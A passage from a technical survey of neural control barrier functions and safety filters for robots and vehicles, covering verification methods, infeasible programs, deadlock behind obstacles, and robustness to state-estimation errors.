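3. For each remaining region, and for each place where regions meet, search for a state where no allowed action works.

The failed check at x = 1 illustrates the search in the third step. The barrier condition requires u ≤ −1, and the actuator requires −u ≤ 0.8. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.2, a contradiction, so no action satisfies both. The verifier searches for a state and non-negative weights that combine the inequalities into such a contradiction. By Farkas's lemma, such weights exist exactly when no action satisfies all the inequalities, so the verifier can handle any linear limits on the actions.

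Places where regions meet need their own check, even though a random sample almost never lands on one. Zhang and colleagues show this with the system

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

where u has no limits, and the barrier h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, whose certified set is a diamond. Wherever the slope of h exists, u affects ḣ, so some action satisfies the condition. At the top corner, (0, 1), the right-hand side of the diamond requires u ≤ −5 and the left-hand side u ≥ 5. The reason is simple: u pushes only sideways, while x₂ rises on its own. At any state in the diamond with x₂ > 0.2, x₂ keeps rising until the state leaves. The same happens downwards below −0.2. Together these states make up 64% of the diamond, although a check that ignored the corners would have approved all of it.

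One condition for a kink in h is that at least one adjoining region has an action that keeps h from falling and doesn't carry the state out of that region. The online filter also has to change, so that at a kink it solves one quadratic program for each adjoining region and executes the action with the smallest correction.

The proof holds for any task policy whose actions the filter corrects in this way. For the obstacle-avoiding aircraft, dReal rejected a 32-neuron barrier because the aircraft's usual controller would have made h fall at a rate of 1.30 at one state. Without steering, h would have risen slightly there. The barrier was sound, and the filter would have corrected the controller at that state.

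The method took 108 seconds to check a barrier with 1,024 neurons on the benchmark with two state variables, and 3.3 hours to check one with two layers of 64 neurons on the benchmark with three. The most demanding case, a spacecraft that has to stay close to another one, had six state variables and a barrier with three layers of 32 neurons. The edge of the certified set touched about 207,000 combinations of active neurons, and the check took 3.9 hours, most of which was used to list them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that run time depends more on the number of state variables than on the size of the network.

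### Bounding the network over whole regions

A verifier can avoid listing linear pieces if it is content with bounds. In 2024 Hu and colleagues published a method of this kind for ReLU networks, which computes the range of values that ḣ could take over a region. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extended the approach to other activation functions. They divide the state space into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions). In each one, they compute

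- two linear functions that enclose the network's value,
- two more for each component of its slope, working backwards through the layers, and
- two for each part of the dynamics, from a first-order approximation plus a bound on its error.

Multiplying the slope by the dynamics would give a nonlinear function, so the method replaces each product with linear bounds. This gives linear lower and upper bounds on the whole barrier condition. If the lower bound is non-negative throughout the simplex, the condition holds there. If the upper bound is negative at some certified state, that state is a counterexample. Otherwise the method cuts the simplex in two across its longest edge and checks both halves.

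In the hand example with |u| ≤ 1 and α = 1, the method starts with the whole interval from −1 to 1. The slope of h could be anything from −1 to 1, so the drift term could be as low as −1. The control term might add nothing, because u has no effect if the slope is 0. The lower bound on the condition is therefore −1, which neither proves nor disproves that the condition holds. The method then cuts the interval at 0. On the right half the slope is exactly −1, and the condition becomes 2 − 2x ≥ 0, which holds up to x = 1. With |u| ≤ 0.8 it becomes 1.8 − 2x ≥ 0, which fails at x = 1, so the method returns that point as a counterexample.

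Vertovec and colleagues verified networks for six benchmarks on a desktop computer with an old graphics card. Their method checked two of the networks in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal timed out on two others. The largest network, with 512 neurons across three layers, took 145 seconds to check. The slowest check took 36 minutes and examined three million simplices. The benchmarks are small systems, and the largest, a cart balancing a pole, has four state variables.

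The check fixes α at 1, so a barrier with a counterexample away from the edge might still pass with a larger α. The method also accepts dynamics given as a neural network, which it bounds in the same way. The proof then applies to the learned model.

### A condition that can also refute

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) finds gaps in the earlier methods for ReLU networks. Bound-based methods such as that of Hu and colleagues treat the slope of a ReLU unit at its kink as an ordinary derivative, but the theorem they rely on requires a function without kinks. The region-by-region method avoids this problem, but it solves nonlinear programs numerically. Solvers often stop at a local optimum, in which case the verifier may miss a counterexample and wrongly approve the barrier. The verifier may also reject a sound barrier,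 because the programs relax some strict inequalities.

Their own condition is for a closed loop ẋ = f(x). The certified set is safe to stay in if and only if, in every linear region that contains a proper piece of the edge,

w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every edge point of that region,

where w is the slope of h in the region. The region includes its own borders, so the corners need no separate check. In the region-by-region method, ten regions that meet at one point can require up to 1,023 checks, one for each combination of regions. Under the new condition they require at most ten.

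The algorithm picks one point where h is positive and one where it is negative, and halves the distance between them until it locates the edge. It then moves from region to region across shared faces, and finds every relevant region if the edge is connected. In each region it minimises w·f(x). A negative result refutes the certificate, even if the minimisation is not exact, because the solver has found a state where h falls. If no result is negative, a linear program (for linear dynamics) or dReal (for nonlinear ones) has to confirm the proof.

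Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates on four systems. Their method proved 17 and refuted the other seven. The region-by-region method proved five, all on the system with two state variables. On the rest, it reached no conclusion or ran out of memory. The refuted certificates included some of the largest networks, so adding neurons did not make a certificate more reliable.

The method is still slow with six state variables, taking 8.6 hours for a network with only 24 neurons. The result also applies only to one fixed policy, because the condition has no free control input. It therefore can't show that a barrier is fit to filter actions proposed by an arbitrary policy.

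The table lists a demanding case for each method. The networks, systems and computers differ, so the times are only a rough guide to what is feasible.

| Method | What the proof covers | Case | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo and colleagues | One closed loop | 8 variables, 2 neurons | 75 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any policy behind the filter | 6 variables, 96 neurons | 3.9 hours |
| Vertovec and colleagues | Any policy behind the filter | At most 4 variables, 128 neurons | 36 minutes |
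| Ren and colleagues | One closed loop | 6 variables, 24 neurons | 8.6 hours |

None of these examples is as large as a drone with a dozen state variables and a network of ordinary size. SEEV, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, uses their exact check while training the barrier. Training networks to be easier to verify may be more promising than speeding up the checks afterwards.

### Guarantees from samples

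Checking finitely many sampled states can prove that the barrier condition holds everywhere, provided its value changes by at most L (its Lipschitz constant) per unit of distance between states. If every state is within r of a sample, and the condition holds at every sample with a margin of at least L·r, then it holds at every state.

For h = 1 − |x| with |u| ≤ 1 and α = 1, the condition is 2 − 2|x| ≥ 0, and its left side has a Lipschitz constant of 2. If the designer can prove only a bound of L = 4, no finite number of samples is enough, because the condition has no margin at the edge, |x| = 1. The certificate h = 0.9 − |x| has a margin of 0.1 at its edge, |x| = 0.9, so 18 samples spaced 0.1 apart are enough to prove it. The same spacing would require 34 million samples in six dimensions and 11 billion in eight.

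Such an argument needs a Lipschitz constant for the network's gradient as well as for its value. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps, so it has no such constant, and the argument works only with smooth activations. For large networks, the provable constants are usually much too high, so the argument needs even more samples.

Statistical verification gives up the claim about every state. A tester draws N random states that the learned value function rates as safe and simulates the fallback policy from each one. If no run fails, the failure rate ε on such states satisfies

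(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

unless an event of probability β has occurred. To show with 99.9999% confidence that fewer than one state in a thousand fails, the tester needs 13,809 successful runs. This number doesn't depend on the number of state variables, which makes the approach attractive for systems that are too large for a solver.

If some runs fail, the tester can raise the threshold that a state's value must exceed until the filter rejects all the failing states. Because the tester adjusts only this one number, the same formula still applies, with ε now the probability that a random state both passes the new threshold and fails. Albert Lin and Somil Bansal developed methods of this kind for reachable sets that a neural network has learned.

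The correction can make a filter too cautious at low speeds. For the car whose filter assumes brakes of 2 m/s², the learned value is d − v²/4, and the worst failing states at speeds up to 4 m/s have a value of almost 4 m. With enough samples, the threshold rises to nearly 4 m, which makes the filter safe at practically all these speeds. But at 1 m/s the filter then requires more than 4 m of distance, when the car needs half a metre.

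A statistical guarantee also holds only for states drawn from the tester's distribution. Reward training can shift a policy towards states where the certificate fails, so the guarantee is much weaker against a policy trained behind the filter than against random proposals.

### Checking the certificate while the machine runs

One way around this is to check only the states that the policy approaches. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) repeatedly verify the certificate in a small region ahead of the machine. They argue that checking the whole state space is wasteful because the machine will visit a negligible part of it. A Lipschitz grid over a d-dimensional unit cube needs about (L/c)^d points for a precision of c, while a grid along one trajectory needs about L/c. With L/c = 10 and six dimensions, that is ten points instead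 of a million.

Henzinger and colleagues' monitor observes the state every ε seconds and computes a region certain to contain the machine for the next 2ε + H seconds, where H is the time a fail-safe needs, for example to stop a vehicle. A verifier then checks the certificate on that region. If it finds a violation, the monitor raises a warning and can activate the fail-safe. They prove that every violation triggers a warning at least H seconds ahead, provided that each check takes less than ε seconds. The extra 2ε covers the current check and the next one. The monitor doesn't need access to the policy.

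For the car at 2 m/s, H is at least 2 seconds, the time it takes to stop. With ε = 0.1 s, the region has to cover everything the car could do in 2.2 seconds, which includes speeds from 0 to 4.2 m/s and distances up to 6.8 m ahead. That is a large region for a verifier to check in a tenth of a second. Faster machines with longer stopping times need even larger regions, which contain more linear pieces. Henzinger and colleagues tested the method with a ReLU barrier on a satellite rendezvous task and report that it detected violations with minimal overhead.

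The monitor can raise false alarms, since it warns about violations anywhere in the region, including places the machine would never reach. It also relies on a fail-safe that works from the current state. But it makes it possible to use a certificate that holds almost everywhere, even though no verifier could approve it as a whole. A policy that heads for the places where the certificate fails triggers the monitor before it gets there.

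### What a proof leaves open

All these proofs are about a mathematical model. Abate divides the uncertainty in such models into a lack of knowledge, for example about a parameter, which more data can reduce, and disturbances that no amount of data will remove. A proof can account for either kind, but only within the bounds that the designer chose.

For ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, the certificate h = 0.9 − |x| has a margin of 0.1, because at its edge the drift is 0.9 and the control can push back with 1. The certificate therefore remains valid if a disturbance pushes the state at a rate of up to 0.1, or if the drift is up to 11% stronger than the model assumes. It fails if the actuator can deliver only 0.85 instead of 1. On the real quadrotor described earlier, the largest measured model errors were more than twice the bound that the team gave the filter, so a proof based on that bound would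 not have covered those moments.

Most of the proofs above also assume that the filter corrects the action continuously, but a computer does so at intervals. With α = 10, the filter for this certificate allows u ≤ 10(0.9 − x) − x for positive x, which is u ≤ 0.09 at x = 0.81. If the policy proposes full power there, the filter reduces it to 0.09. If the filter updates every 0.2 seconds, the state reaches 1.009 before the next update, which is inside the failure set, where the drift is too strong for the actuator to reverse. The state can cross the certified edge between updates whenever the interval is longer than about 95 milliseconds. With α = 1 the limit is 0.69 seconds, so a designer who raises α after verification to make the filter less intrusive may lose safety, although the barrier condition still holds at every state.

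A proof also covers only the region that the verifier checked. For the cart and pole, Vertovec and colleagues checked cart speeds up to 3 m/s, and their safe set restricts only the cart's position. If h is still positive at 3 m/s, the cart could speed up past the checked region without violating the condition anywhere inside it. The proof also assumes that the filter knows the true state, not an estimate with measurement errors. It covers only the certificate, so the whole system needs its own tests.

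Later changes can also void a proof. A certificate for one closed loop needs a new check after any change to the policy, as in the example of the fine-tuned braking policy, whereas a control barrier function does not. Both need a new proof if their own weights change, because the old proof covers only the old network. This happens when the designer retrains the filter on new failures or rounds its weights to fit a small on-board computer.

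## When no action is allowed, or the system stops moving

A valid control barrier function always leaves the filter at least one action that satisfies its condition, but a learned one may leave none, even though the machine must still receive a command at the next time step. A filter can also fail without doing anything unsafe by causing deadlock, in which the machine stops short of its goal and stays there.

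### When the program has no solution

At each step, the car's filter looks for the acceleration closest to the proposal that satisfies ḣ ≥ −αh and lies between −1 and +1 m/s². This program has no solution exactly when even the best available action lets h fall too fast:

max over allowed u of ḣ(x, u) < −αh(x).

Take the barrier learned from data that imply brakes of 2 m/s², h = d − v²/4. Its rate of change is −v(1 + u/2), so the barrier condition becomes

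u ≤ 2αh/v − 2.

At the edge of the certified set, where h = 0, the car would have to brake at 2 m/s², but its brakes deliver only 1. The program has no solution even before that, once d < v²/4 + v/(2α). The table compares this threshold, for α = 1, with the distance the car needs to stop.

| Speed (m/s) | Program has no solution below (m) | Car needs to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
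| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |

At 1 m/s and 0.6 m from the wall, the program has no solution, although full braking would stop the car before the wall. At 3 m/s and 4 m, the false-safe state described earlier, the program still has a solution. An engineer who treats the lack of a solution as an alarm therefore gets false alarms at low speed and late ones at high speed. If the engineer had also entered the wrong braking limit, the program would always have a solution, so there would be no alarm, and the car would brake half as hard as the filter commanded.

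Two individually sound barriers can also conflict. If a wall ahead requires u ≤ −0.5 and a vehicle close behind requires u ≥ −0.2, each barrier allows some actions, but no action satisfies both.

### What the filter does instead

Many implementations relax the condition to ḣ ≥ −αh − s, where s ≥ 0 is a slack variable penalized in the objective. The program then always has a solution, but safety is no longer guaranteed because the barrier condition fails wherever s is positive.

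Slack can weaken the filter even where a solution exists. Suppose the car has the correct barrier and is at its edge at 2 m/s, and the policy proposes full acceleration. With a cost of s² on the slack s, the program minimises (u − 1)² + 4(1 + u)², which gives u = −0.6, so the car brakes at 0.6 m/s² when it should brake at 1 m/s². A larger proposal weakens the braking further. If nothing clips the policy's output, a proposal of +9 makes the program return full acceleration. A policy trained for reward could learn to make such proposals. Multiplying the cost by 100 brings the braking back to 0.995 m/s² for a proposal of +1, but a large enough proposal can still override the filter. A cost proportional to s works better, because above a certain weight (2 in this example) the program uses no slack when it has a solution. That weight grows with the size of the proposal, so the filter should clip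 proposals first.

Another common shortcut is to find the smallest correction without considering the actuator limits, then clip the corrected action to the allowed range. For the car, this gives full braking, which is the best it can do. With several actuators, clipping can miss an allowed action that satisfies the condition. If the condition is 2u₁ + u₂ ≥ 2.8, each component must stay between −1 and 1, and the policy proposes (0, 0), the smallest correction gives (1.12, 0.56). Clipping changes this to (1, 0.56), for which 2u₁ + u₂ is only 2.56, although (1, 0.8) would have satisfied the condition.

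A filter can also hand control to a fallback policy. The barrier's guarantee no longer applies, but the machine stays safe if the fallback can succeed from the machine's current state. Full braking stops the car in time when it is moving at 1 m/s and is 0.6 m from the wall. At 3 m/s and 3.7 m from the wall, the car brakes fully but still hits the wall at 1.3 m/s.

If a predictive filter's search for a safe plan fails, the filter executes the next action of the plan it found one step earlier. That plan still ends in the safe terminal set, so the safety guarantee holds as long as the model's errors stay within their bound.

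The relaxed filter of He and colleagues, described earlier, amounts to slack of a fixed size, which a tighter state constraint offsets.

### Barriers trained for the actuator limits

It is better to train the barrier so that the problem rarely arises. Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, start from a high-order barrier that ignores the actuator limits and subtract a learned term from it,

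(N(x) − N(xₑ))²,

where N is a neural network and xₑ is a state that the designer knows to be safe. The term is never negative, so it can only shrink the certified set. It is zero at xₑ, so the set can't become empty.

Training then alternates between two steps. A search moves sampled states along the edge of the certified set towards the places where the best available action falls furthest short of the condition. Gradient descent then changes the network to reduce the shortfall at the worst of these states. Training with a single counterexample at a time never finished, so each search uses a batch of 500. The loss also has a term that rewards a larger certified set.

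The test system was a simulated quadcopter balancing a pendulum, with ten state variables and four inputs. The constraint limited the combined tilt of the vehicle and pendulum. The table compares the learned barrier with a predictive controller and with a hand-designed barrier whose parameters an optimiser tuned for the same goal.

| Filter | Edge states with a safe action | Runs that stayed in the set | Volume of the set (learned = 1) |
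|---|---|---|---|
| Learned barrier | 99.0% | 99.0–99.6% | 1 |
| Hand-designed barrier | 78.7% | 78.7–80.3% | 54 |
| Predictive controller | not measured | 99.1–99.5% | 0.08 |

The hand-designed set is so large because it includes many states from which the actuators cannot keep the pendulum safe. For example, it places no limit on how fast the pendulum may swing through the upright position. The predictive controller should be perfectly safe in theory, but Liu and colleagues note that its solver sometimes fails to find a solution that exists and returns an unsafe action. A stored plan would help when this happens.

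The learned barrier performed well, but the test was easy. The three nominal controllers were zero input and two stabilising regulators, and each run ended just after the state first reached the edge. A policy that keeps pushing toward the edge for a whole run would reach many more edge states. If 1% of these states have no safe action and the policy visits 100 independent ones, it has only a 37% chance of avoiding every bad state. The worst shortfall the search found was almost nine times the average, so reaching a bad state could do serious damage.

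### Choosing the least harmful action

When failure is unavoidable, a filter should still make it as mild as possible. *FAITH* trains one network to do this and to make ordinary corrections as well. Its safety critic Q(s, a) is a reachability critic with the sign reversed, so it predicts peak harm, the worst violation after action a. Harm is positive inside the failure set, so an action is acceptable if Q(s, a) + δ ≤ 0, where δ is a margin. The filter network takes the state and the proposal p and outputs an action a. Training minimises

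‖a − p‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, a) + δ).

If some action is acceptable, a large λ makes the filter choose an acceptable action close to p. If no action is acceptable, the second term is positive for every action and the loss becomes ‖a − p‖² + λQ(s, a) plus a constant. The filter then moves towards the action with the lowest predicted harm, so it doesn't need a separate recovery controller or a way to detect that no action is acceptable.

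How far can it miss the least harmful action a*? Since the chosen action a has the lowest loss,

‖a − p‖² + λQ(s, a) ≤ ‖a* − p‖² + λQ(s, a*).

Dropping the first term and rearranging gives

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*) ≤ ‖a* − p‖²/λ ≤ D²/λ,

where D is the greatest distance between two allowed actions. For the car, D is 2, so λ = 100 limits the excess to 0.04. The bound assumes that the network minimises the loss exactly for every input. It also covers only predicted harm, so it doesn't limit the damage if the critic is wrong.

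The main tests used a simulated G1 humanoid with 29 joints, which had to keep every part of its body out of a protected region representing a person. In the first task it followed walking commands, and in the second it was also pushed at the start of each episode. The comparison was a simpler barrier that filters only the robot's horizontal velocity. The table gives that barrier's safest setting for each task, with ties broken by higher return. Each figure comes from 4,096 runs.

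| Task | Filter | Safe runs | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | none | 80.4% | 2,428 |
| Walking | velocity barrier | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Walking | *FAITH* | 99.95% | 2,365 |
| Walking with a push | none | 21.5% | 123 |
| Walking with a push | velocity barrier | 84.5% | 116 |
| Walking with a push | *FAITH* | 85.5% | 80 |

In the walking task, the learned filter kept 97% of the unfiltered return. A less cautious setting of the velocity barrier came close, with 99.71% safe runs and a return of 2,362. In the push task, the learned filter's safety advantage could be due to chance, and the return fell by a third. The robot had learned to let itself fall away from the protected region, which the task counts as safe. In the runs where every method violated the constraint, the average peak violation was 40% smaller with the learned filter than with no filter, but only 7% smaller than with the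 best velocity barrier.

The paper describes the condition on Q as a practical safety estimate, not a formal certificate, because discounting and network errors make the learned critic differ from the true one. In demonstrations, a real G1 recovered from a light push and fell away from some boxes after a stronger one, but the paper gives no failure rates. The harm measure also doesn't account for how hard the robot hits something.

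### Training against filters that are too weak

*FAITH*'s smaller experiments are more informative about exploitation. A point with an acceleration limit of 1 had to stay between positions −1 and 1, but earned more reward the closer it came to −2 or 2. The task policies were trained with PPO behind different filters, and the table shows their results from starting states where the point could stay between −1 and 1.

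| Filter | Safe runs | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Exact barrier | 100% | −219.4 |
| Speed at most 0.5 × distance to the edge | 99.95% | −241.4 |
| Speed at most 3 × distance to the edge | 0% | −187.5 |
| *FAITH* | 100% | −220.6 |
| *FAITH*, a quarter of the usual λ | 0.01% | −208.2 |
| *FAITH*, filter frozen and new policy trained | 99.98% | −221.1 |

The two speed rules have the same form as the earlier requirement v ≤ γd, and they also ignore the acceleration limit. The strict rule is cautious enough for this to do no harm, but the loose rule lets the point approach the edge too fast to stop. Every run with the loose rule broke the constraint, and the policy earned more than any safe policy could. The same happened with a *FAITH* filter that had a weak penalty. Halving λ left 99.99% of runs safe, while quartering it left almost none, which fits the earlier point that a linear penalty works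 above a certain weight and fails below it.

Of the studies described here, the one in the last row comes closest to training a policy behind a frozen learned filter and looking for exploitation. The new policy found almost no errors in the filter, and none on a second task, a simulated car driving in circles. But the filter had trained alongside an earlier policy with the same reward, so its training data probably covered the states that the new policy was trained to reach. A new task would be a harder test. The safety rates are also slightly inflated, because the team picked the safest of three late versions of each policy.

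### A robot stuck behind an obstacle

Deadlock can occur even when the barrier is correct and the program always has a solution. Suppose a point robot with ẋ = u has its goal at the origin, and its policy proposes moving straight towards it with u = −x. A disc of radius 1 m centred at (0, 2) lies in the way. A robot coming from directly behind the disc touches it at (0, 3), where the policy proposes (0, −3). This velocity points straight into the disc, so the filter reduces it to zero and the robot stays 3 m from its goal.

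If the robot is slightly to one side, the filter removes only the part of the proposal that points into the disc, and the robot slides along the edge. With θ as its angle from the stuck point, seen from the centre of the disc,

dθ/dt = 2 sin θ.

The equilibrium is unstable, so any offset grows. After a sideways push of 1 cm, the robot reaches the side of the disc in about 2.6 seconds and goes on to the goal. In practice, the equilibrium delays the robot by a few seconds.

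If a wide wall along x₂ = 3 replaces the disc, the filter at the wall lets through only the sideways part of the proposal, −x₁, which pulls the robot back towards (0, 3). An offset of 1 m from that point shrinks to 5 cm in three seconds. The equilibrium at (0, 3) is stable, and the robot escapes only if something pushes it past the end of the wall.

The edge of the disc curves more sharply than the goal-centred circle through the stuck point, so sliding along it brings the robot closer to the goal. The wall is flatter than that circle, so sliding along it takes the robot further away. If the policy heads straight for the goal, any stretch of edge flatter than the circle holds the robot at the stuck point.

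### General results

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, turn this into a test. They study a program that combines a barrier with a control Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal and which some action can always reduce. For the point robot, the program can stop at an edge point only if the slopes of V and h are parallel there, ∇V = c∇h. The equilibrium is stable if

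H_V − cH_h > 0,

where H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives. Only the direction along the edge matters for the point robot, because the barrier controls motion across it.

A disc can therefore also trap the robot. In their simulation, V = 3x₁² + x₂²/2 and the disc has radius 1.5 and centre (0, 3). At the stuck point (0, 4.5), c is 3, and the test along the edge gives 6 − 3 = 3, so the point is stable. A robot that started well away from the obstacle, at (4, 4), ended up there. With V = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, the test gives 1 − 3 = −2 and the robot escapes. Whether the robot gets stuck therefore depends on the task policy as well as the obstacle. A policy that corrects sideways errors much more strongly than it moves forward, as one trained to follow a line might, can get stuck behind a round obstacle.

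In *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) found that such a program can also stop the robot in open space. If the robot drifts away from the goal (ẋ = x + u), the program can leave it at a distance of √(2/p) from the goal, where p is the weight on reducing the Lyapunov function V. This distance is 1.4 for p = 1 and 0.14 for p = 100. They remove these stops by first computing a controller that steers to the goal and then letting the program correct it. The stuck point behind a disc remains for every p. They point out that, for topological reasons, no smooth controller can bring the robot to the goal from every starting point when there is a disc to avoid.

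The filters in most of the studies so far only correct a proposed action and contain no V. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a filter adds equilibria only at the edge of the certified set, assuming that the unfiltered controller reaches the goal from everywhere. The positions of these equilibria don't depend on α or on which barrier function describes the set, so retuning α or retraining a neural barrier can't remove a deadlock unless the shape of the certified set changes.

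They also count the equilibria. For a system with two state variables and one bounded obstacle, the number is always odd, with one more saddle point (an equilibrium that a small push can move the system away from) than stable points. The smooth disc has one saddle and no stable point. A dent or a flat stretch can add a stable one.

This matters for learned barriers because the set that a ReLU network certifies has flat sides. Suppose a network approximates the disc by a regular octagon of the same width, and one side faces directly away from the goal. The middle of that side is now a stable equilibrium, and a robot that arrives within 41 cm of it gets stuck. With the goal 2 m from the centre, the octagon has a stable equilibrium for about half of all possible goal directions. With 64 sides, the robot gets stuck only if it arrives within 5 cm of the equilibrium, so ordinary disturbances would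 often free it.

A deadlocked system can keep moving. Mestres and colleagues give a three-dimensional example in which the state circles endlessly on the surface of a ball-shaped obstacle without getting closer to the goal. A detector that checks for zero speed would miss this.

### How training interacts with deadlock

Reward training can teach the policy to go around an obstacle, since the policy loses reward while it is stuck. If proposed actions differ only in how hard they push into the obstacle, the filter maps them to the same executed action (action aliasing), so they have the same outcome. But the filter preserves sideways differences, which affect the reward.

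Whether this helps depends on the reward. Suppose the robot is at the middle of a wall that extends 4 m to each side, and its goal is 3 m away, directly across the wall. It moves at up to 1 m/s and every second loses reward equal to its distance from the goal in metres. Standing still loses 3 per second. Going around the end of the wall takes 9 seconds and loses about 27.4, because the robot first has to move away from the goal. Standing still is therefore the better policy in any episode shorter than about 9.1 seconds. Heavy discounting also favors standing still.

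Penalising corrections can make the stall permanent. A policy that keeps pushing into the wall is penalised at every step, and it can avoid the penalty by proposing a zero action. The robot would then stay where it is even without the filter, but the intervention count drops to zero, so the policy looks as if it has learned to be safe.

Exploration noise during training can also hide the problem, because it soon pushes the robot off an unstable equilibrium. Engineers often switch this noise off in deployment, and the robot may then stay at that point until a disturbance moves it.

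There is some evidence that training with the filter helps policies work around it. In *FAITH*'s circling task, a policy trained through the filter earned 19.2, while one that got the filter only after training earned 9.0. The experiment did not measure stalls, so deadlock may have had little to do with the difference.

### Several robots

Two robots that have to swap places can block each other. Each robot's policy commands it to drive straight ahead, its filter cancels the command to keep the required distance, and both robots stop. In open space, a small sideways offset usually resolves this, as it does for the disc. In a corridor too narrow for them to pass at that distance, one of them has to back out.

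The clearest report of deadlock with a learned filter is in *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025), which trains a barrier on reachability values. In a long simulation with several vehicles avoiding each other, deadlock occurred with every barrier method tested, not only the learned one. The vehicles' controllers kept driving them towards the unsafe regions, and none of them got through.

The team added a check for this stall. If two vehicles keep similar headings for 100 consecutive time steps (one second), a special controller takes over for the next 100 steps. Its actions still go through the filter, so the escape is as safe as any other motion. The team had to tune the waiting time, since a short wait interrupts vehicles that are merely travelling in the same direction and a long one wastes time.

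*LIVEPOINT* (2025) slightly changes the robots' velocities before they block each other. The method provably has a unique solution as long as the two robots' velocities differ. Two stopped robots have the same velocity, so the adjustment has to come before both stop.

### Ways out and their side effects

The usual remedy for a single robot is to add a navigation layer that steers the task policy away from places where the robot would get stuck (*Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, 2025). The paper treats unwanted equilibria as a limitation of all filters that do not plan ahead. The navigation layer needs a map of the obstacles, and a wrong map can send the robot into a dead end. A predictive filter doesn't automatically solve the problem, because it looks for the plan closest to what the task policy proposed, and that plan may be to stop.

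Reis and colleagues instead rotate V while the robot is near an obstacle, so that the slope of V never lines up with that of h. In simulation, this removed the trap behind the disc. This works because the rotation gives the controller a memory, so the same position can lead to different actions. But it adds a constraint to the program, and Tan and Dimarogonas object that Reis and colleagues only assume the larger program still has a solution. A designer who uses the rotation to prevent deadlock may therefore make the program infeasible.

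Modulation bends the robot's motion around the obstacle. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) combines it with barrier functions. Directly behind a round obstacle, the robot still has to choose between left and right. If noise keeps reversing the choice, the robot can chatter between the two, so the controller should stick to one side once it has picked it.

Learning can also help reduce the time a robot spends stuck. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a framework in which an ensemble of neural networks predicts this time and the controller minimises it. Like any learned part of a filter, the ensemble can be wrong in unfamiliar states. If the barrier condition stays a hard constraint, a wrong prediction delays the robot but does not cause a collision.

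## Errors in perception and state estimation

A safety filter acts on an estimate of the state, so it can allow a dangerous action when the estimate is wrong, even if its certificate is correct. Suppose the car's filter uses the exact barrier h = d − v²/2 and brakes fully once the estimated distance falls to v²/2, but the camera overestimates distance by 0.3 m. At 2 m/s, the filter starts braking at an estimated 2 m, when the car is 1.7 m from the wall, and the car hits it at about 0.8 m/s. To allow for an overestimate of up to 0.3 m, the filter has to start braking at an estimated 2.3 m.

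Speed errors matter more as the car gets faster. If the true speed is up to 0.1 m/s higher than the estimate, the car needs about 20 cm of extra distance at an estimated 2 m/s and 40 cm at 4 m/s. The formal proofs described earlier cover neither error, because they assume the filter knows the true state.

### A barrier condition for uncertain measurements

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derive a condition that a filter can check without knowing the true state. For control-affine dynamics, the ordinary barrier condition at the true state x is

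F(x) + G(x)·u + αh(x) ≥ 0,

where F is the rate at which h changes without any action, and G is how much each unit of action adds to that rate. The filter has only the estimate x̂, which lies within ε of x. Suppose that F changes by at most L_F per unit of distance between states, G by at most L_G, and αh by at most L_h. Moving from x̂ to x can then lower the left side by at most ε(L_F + L_h + L_G‖u‖). The filter therefore requires

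F(x̂) + G(x̂)·u + αh(x̂) ≥ ε(L_F + L_h + L_G‖u‖).

Any action that passes this test satisfies the ordinary condition at every state within ε of the estimate. When ε = 0, the two conditions are the same. The required margin grows with the size of the action because G multiplies the action, so an error in G caused by a wrong state estimate makes the effect of a strong correction less certain than that of a weak one.

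For the car, F and G are both −v, so an error in distance affects only the term αh. The condition becomes v(1 + u) ≤ α(ĥ − 0.3), where ĥ is the barrier's value at the estimated state. At 2 m/s, this correctly requires full braking at an estimated 2.3 m, which is the 2 m stopping distance plus 0.3 m for the error.

With a speed error of up to 0.1 m/s, the condition is stricter than physically necessary. F and G each change by 1 per m/s, and αh by up to 4α per m/s at speeds up to 4 m/s. With α = 1, even full braking satisfies the condition only if ĥ ≥ 0.1 × (1 + 4 + 1) = 0.6. At 2 m/s the car needs only 20 cm of extra distance, but the constant L_h must also cover the fastest speed. The program has no solution when ĥ is between 0 and 0.6, so the filter needs a fallback there.

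The action can also become useless when ‖G(x̂)‖ is no larger than εL_G, because each unit of action then removes at least as much margin as it can add. The best action is zero, and the condition holds only if the machine would stay safe without control. For the car, this happens when its estimated speed is below 0.1 m/s, because it could be rolling either way and a negative u could raise or lower h.

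Dean and colleagues also turn the condition around to ask how accurate an estimator has to be. If the actuators have no limits, the filter has an allowed action as long as ε is smaller than the larger of

‖G(x̂)‖/L_G and (F(x̂) + αh(x̂))/(L_F + L_h).

Guaranteeing this for a given true state requires a tolerance half as large, because the estimate can already be ε away from that state.

They then model the estimator's error at a state as at most Lγ + σ/√n, where n is the number of training states within a distance γ of that state, and L and σ are constants. If Lγ is 0.1 and σ is 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.2 takes more than 100 training states nearby, and guaranteeing an error below 0.15 takes more than 400. The designer should therefore collect the most images where the tolerance is smallest. A bound of this form holds with high probability for one class of regression methods, but for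 neural networks it is only a simplified model.

### Tests on a Segway

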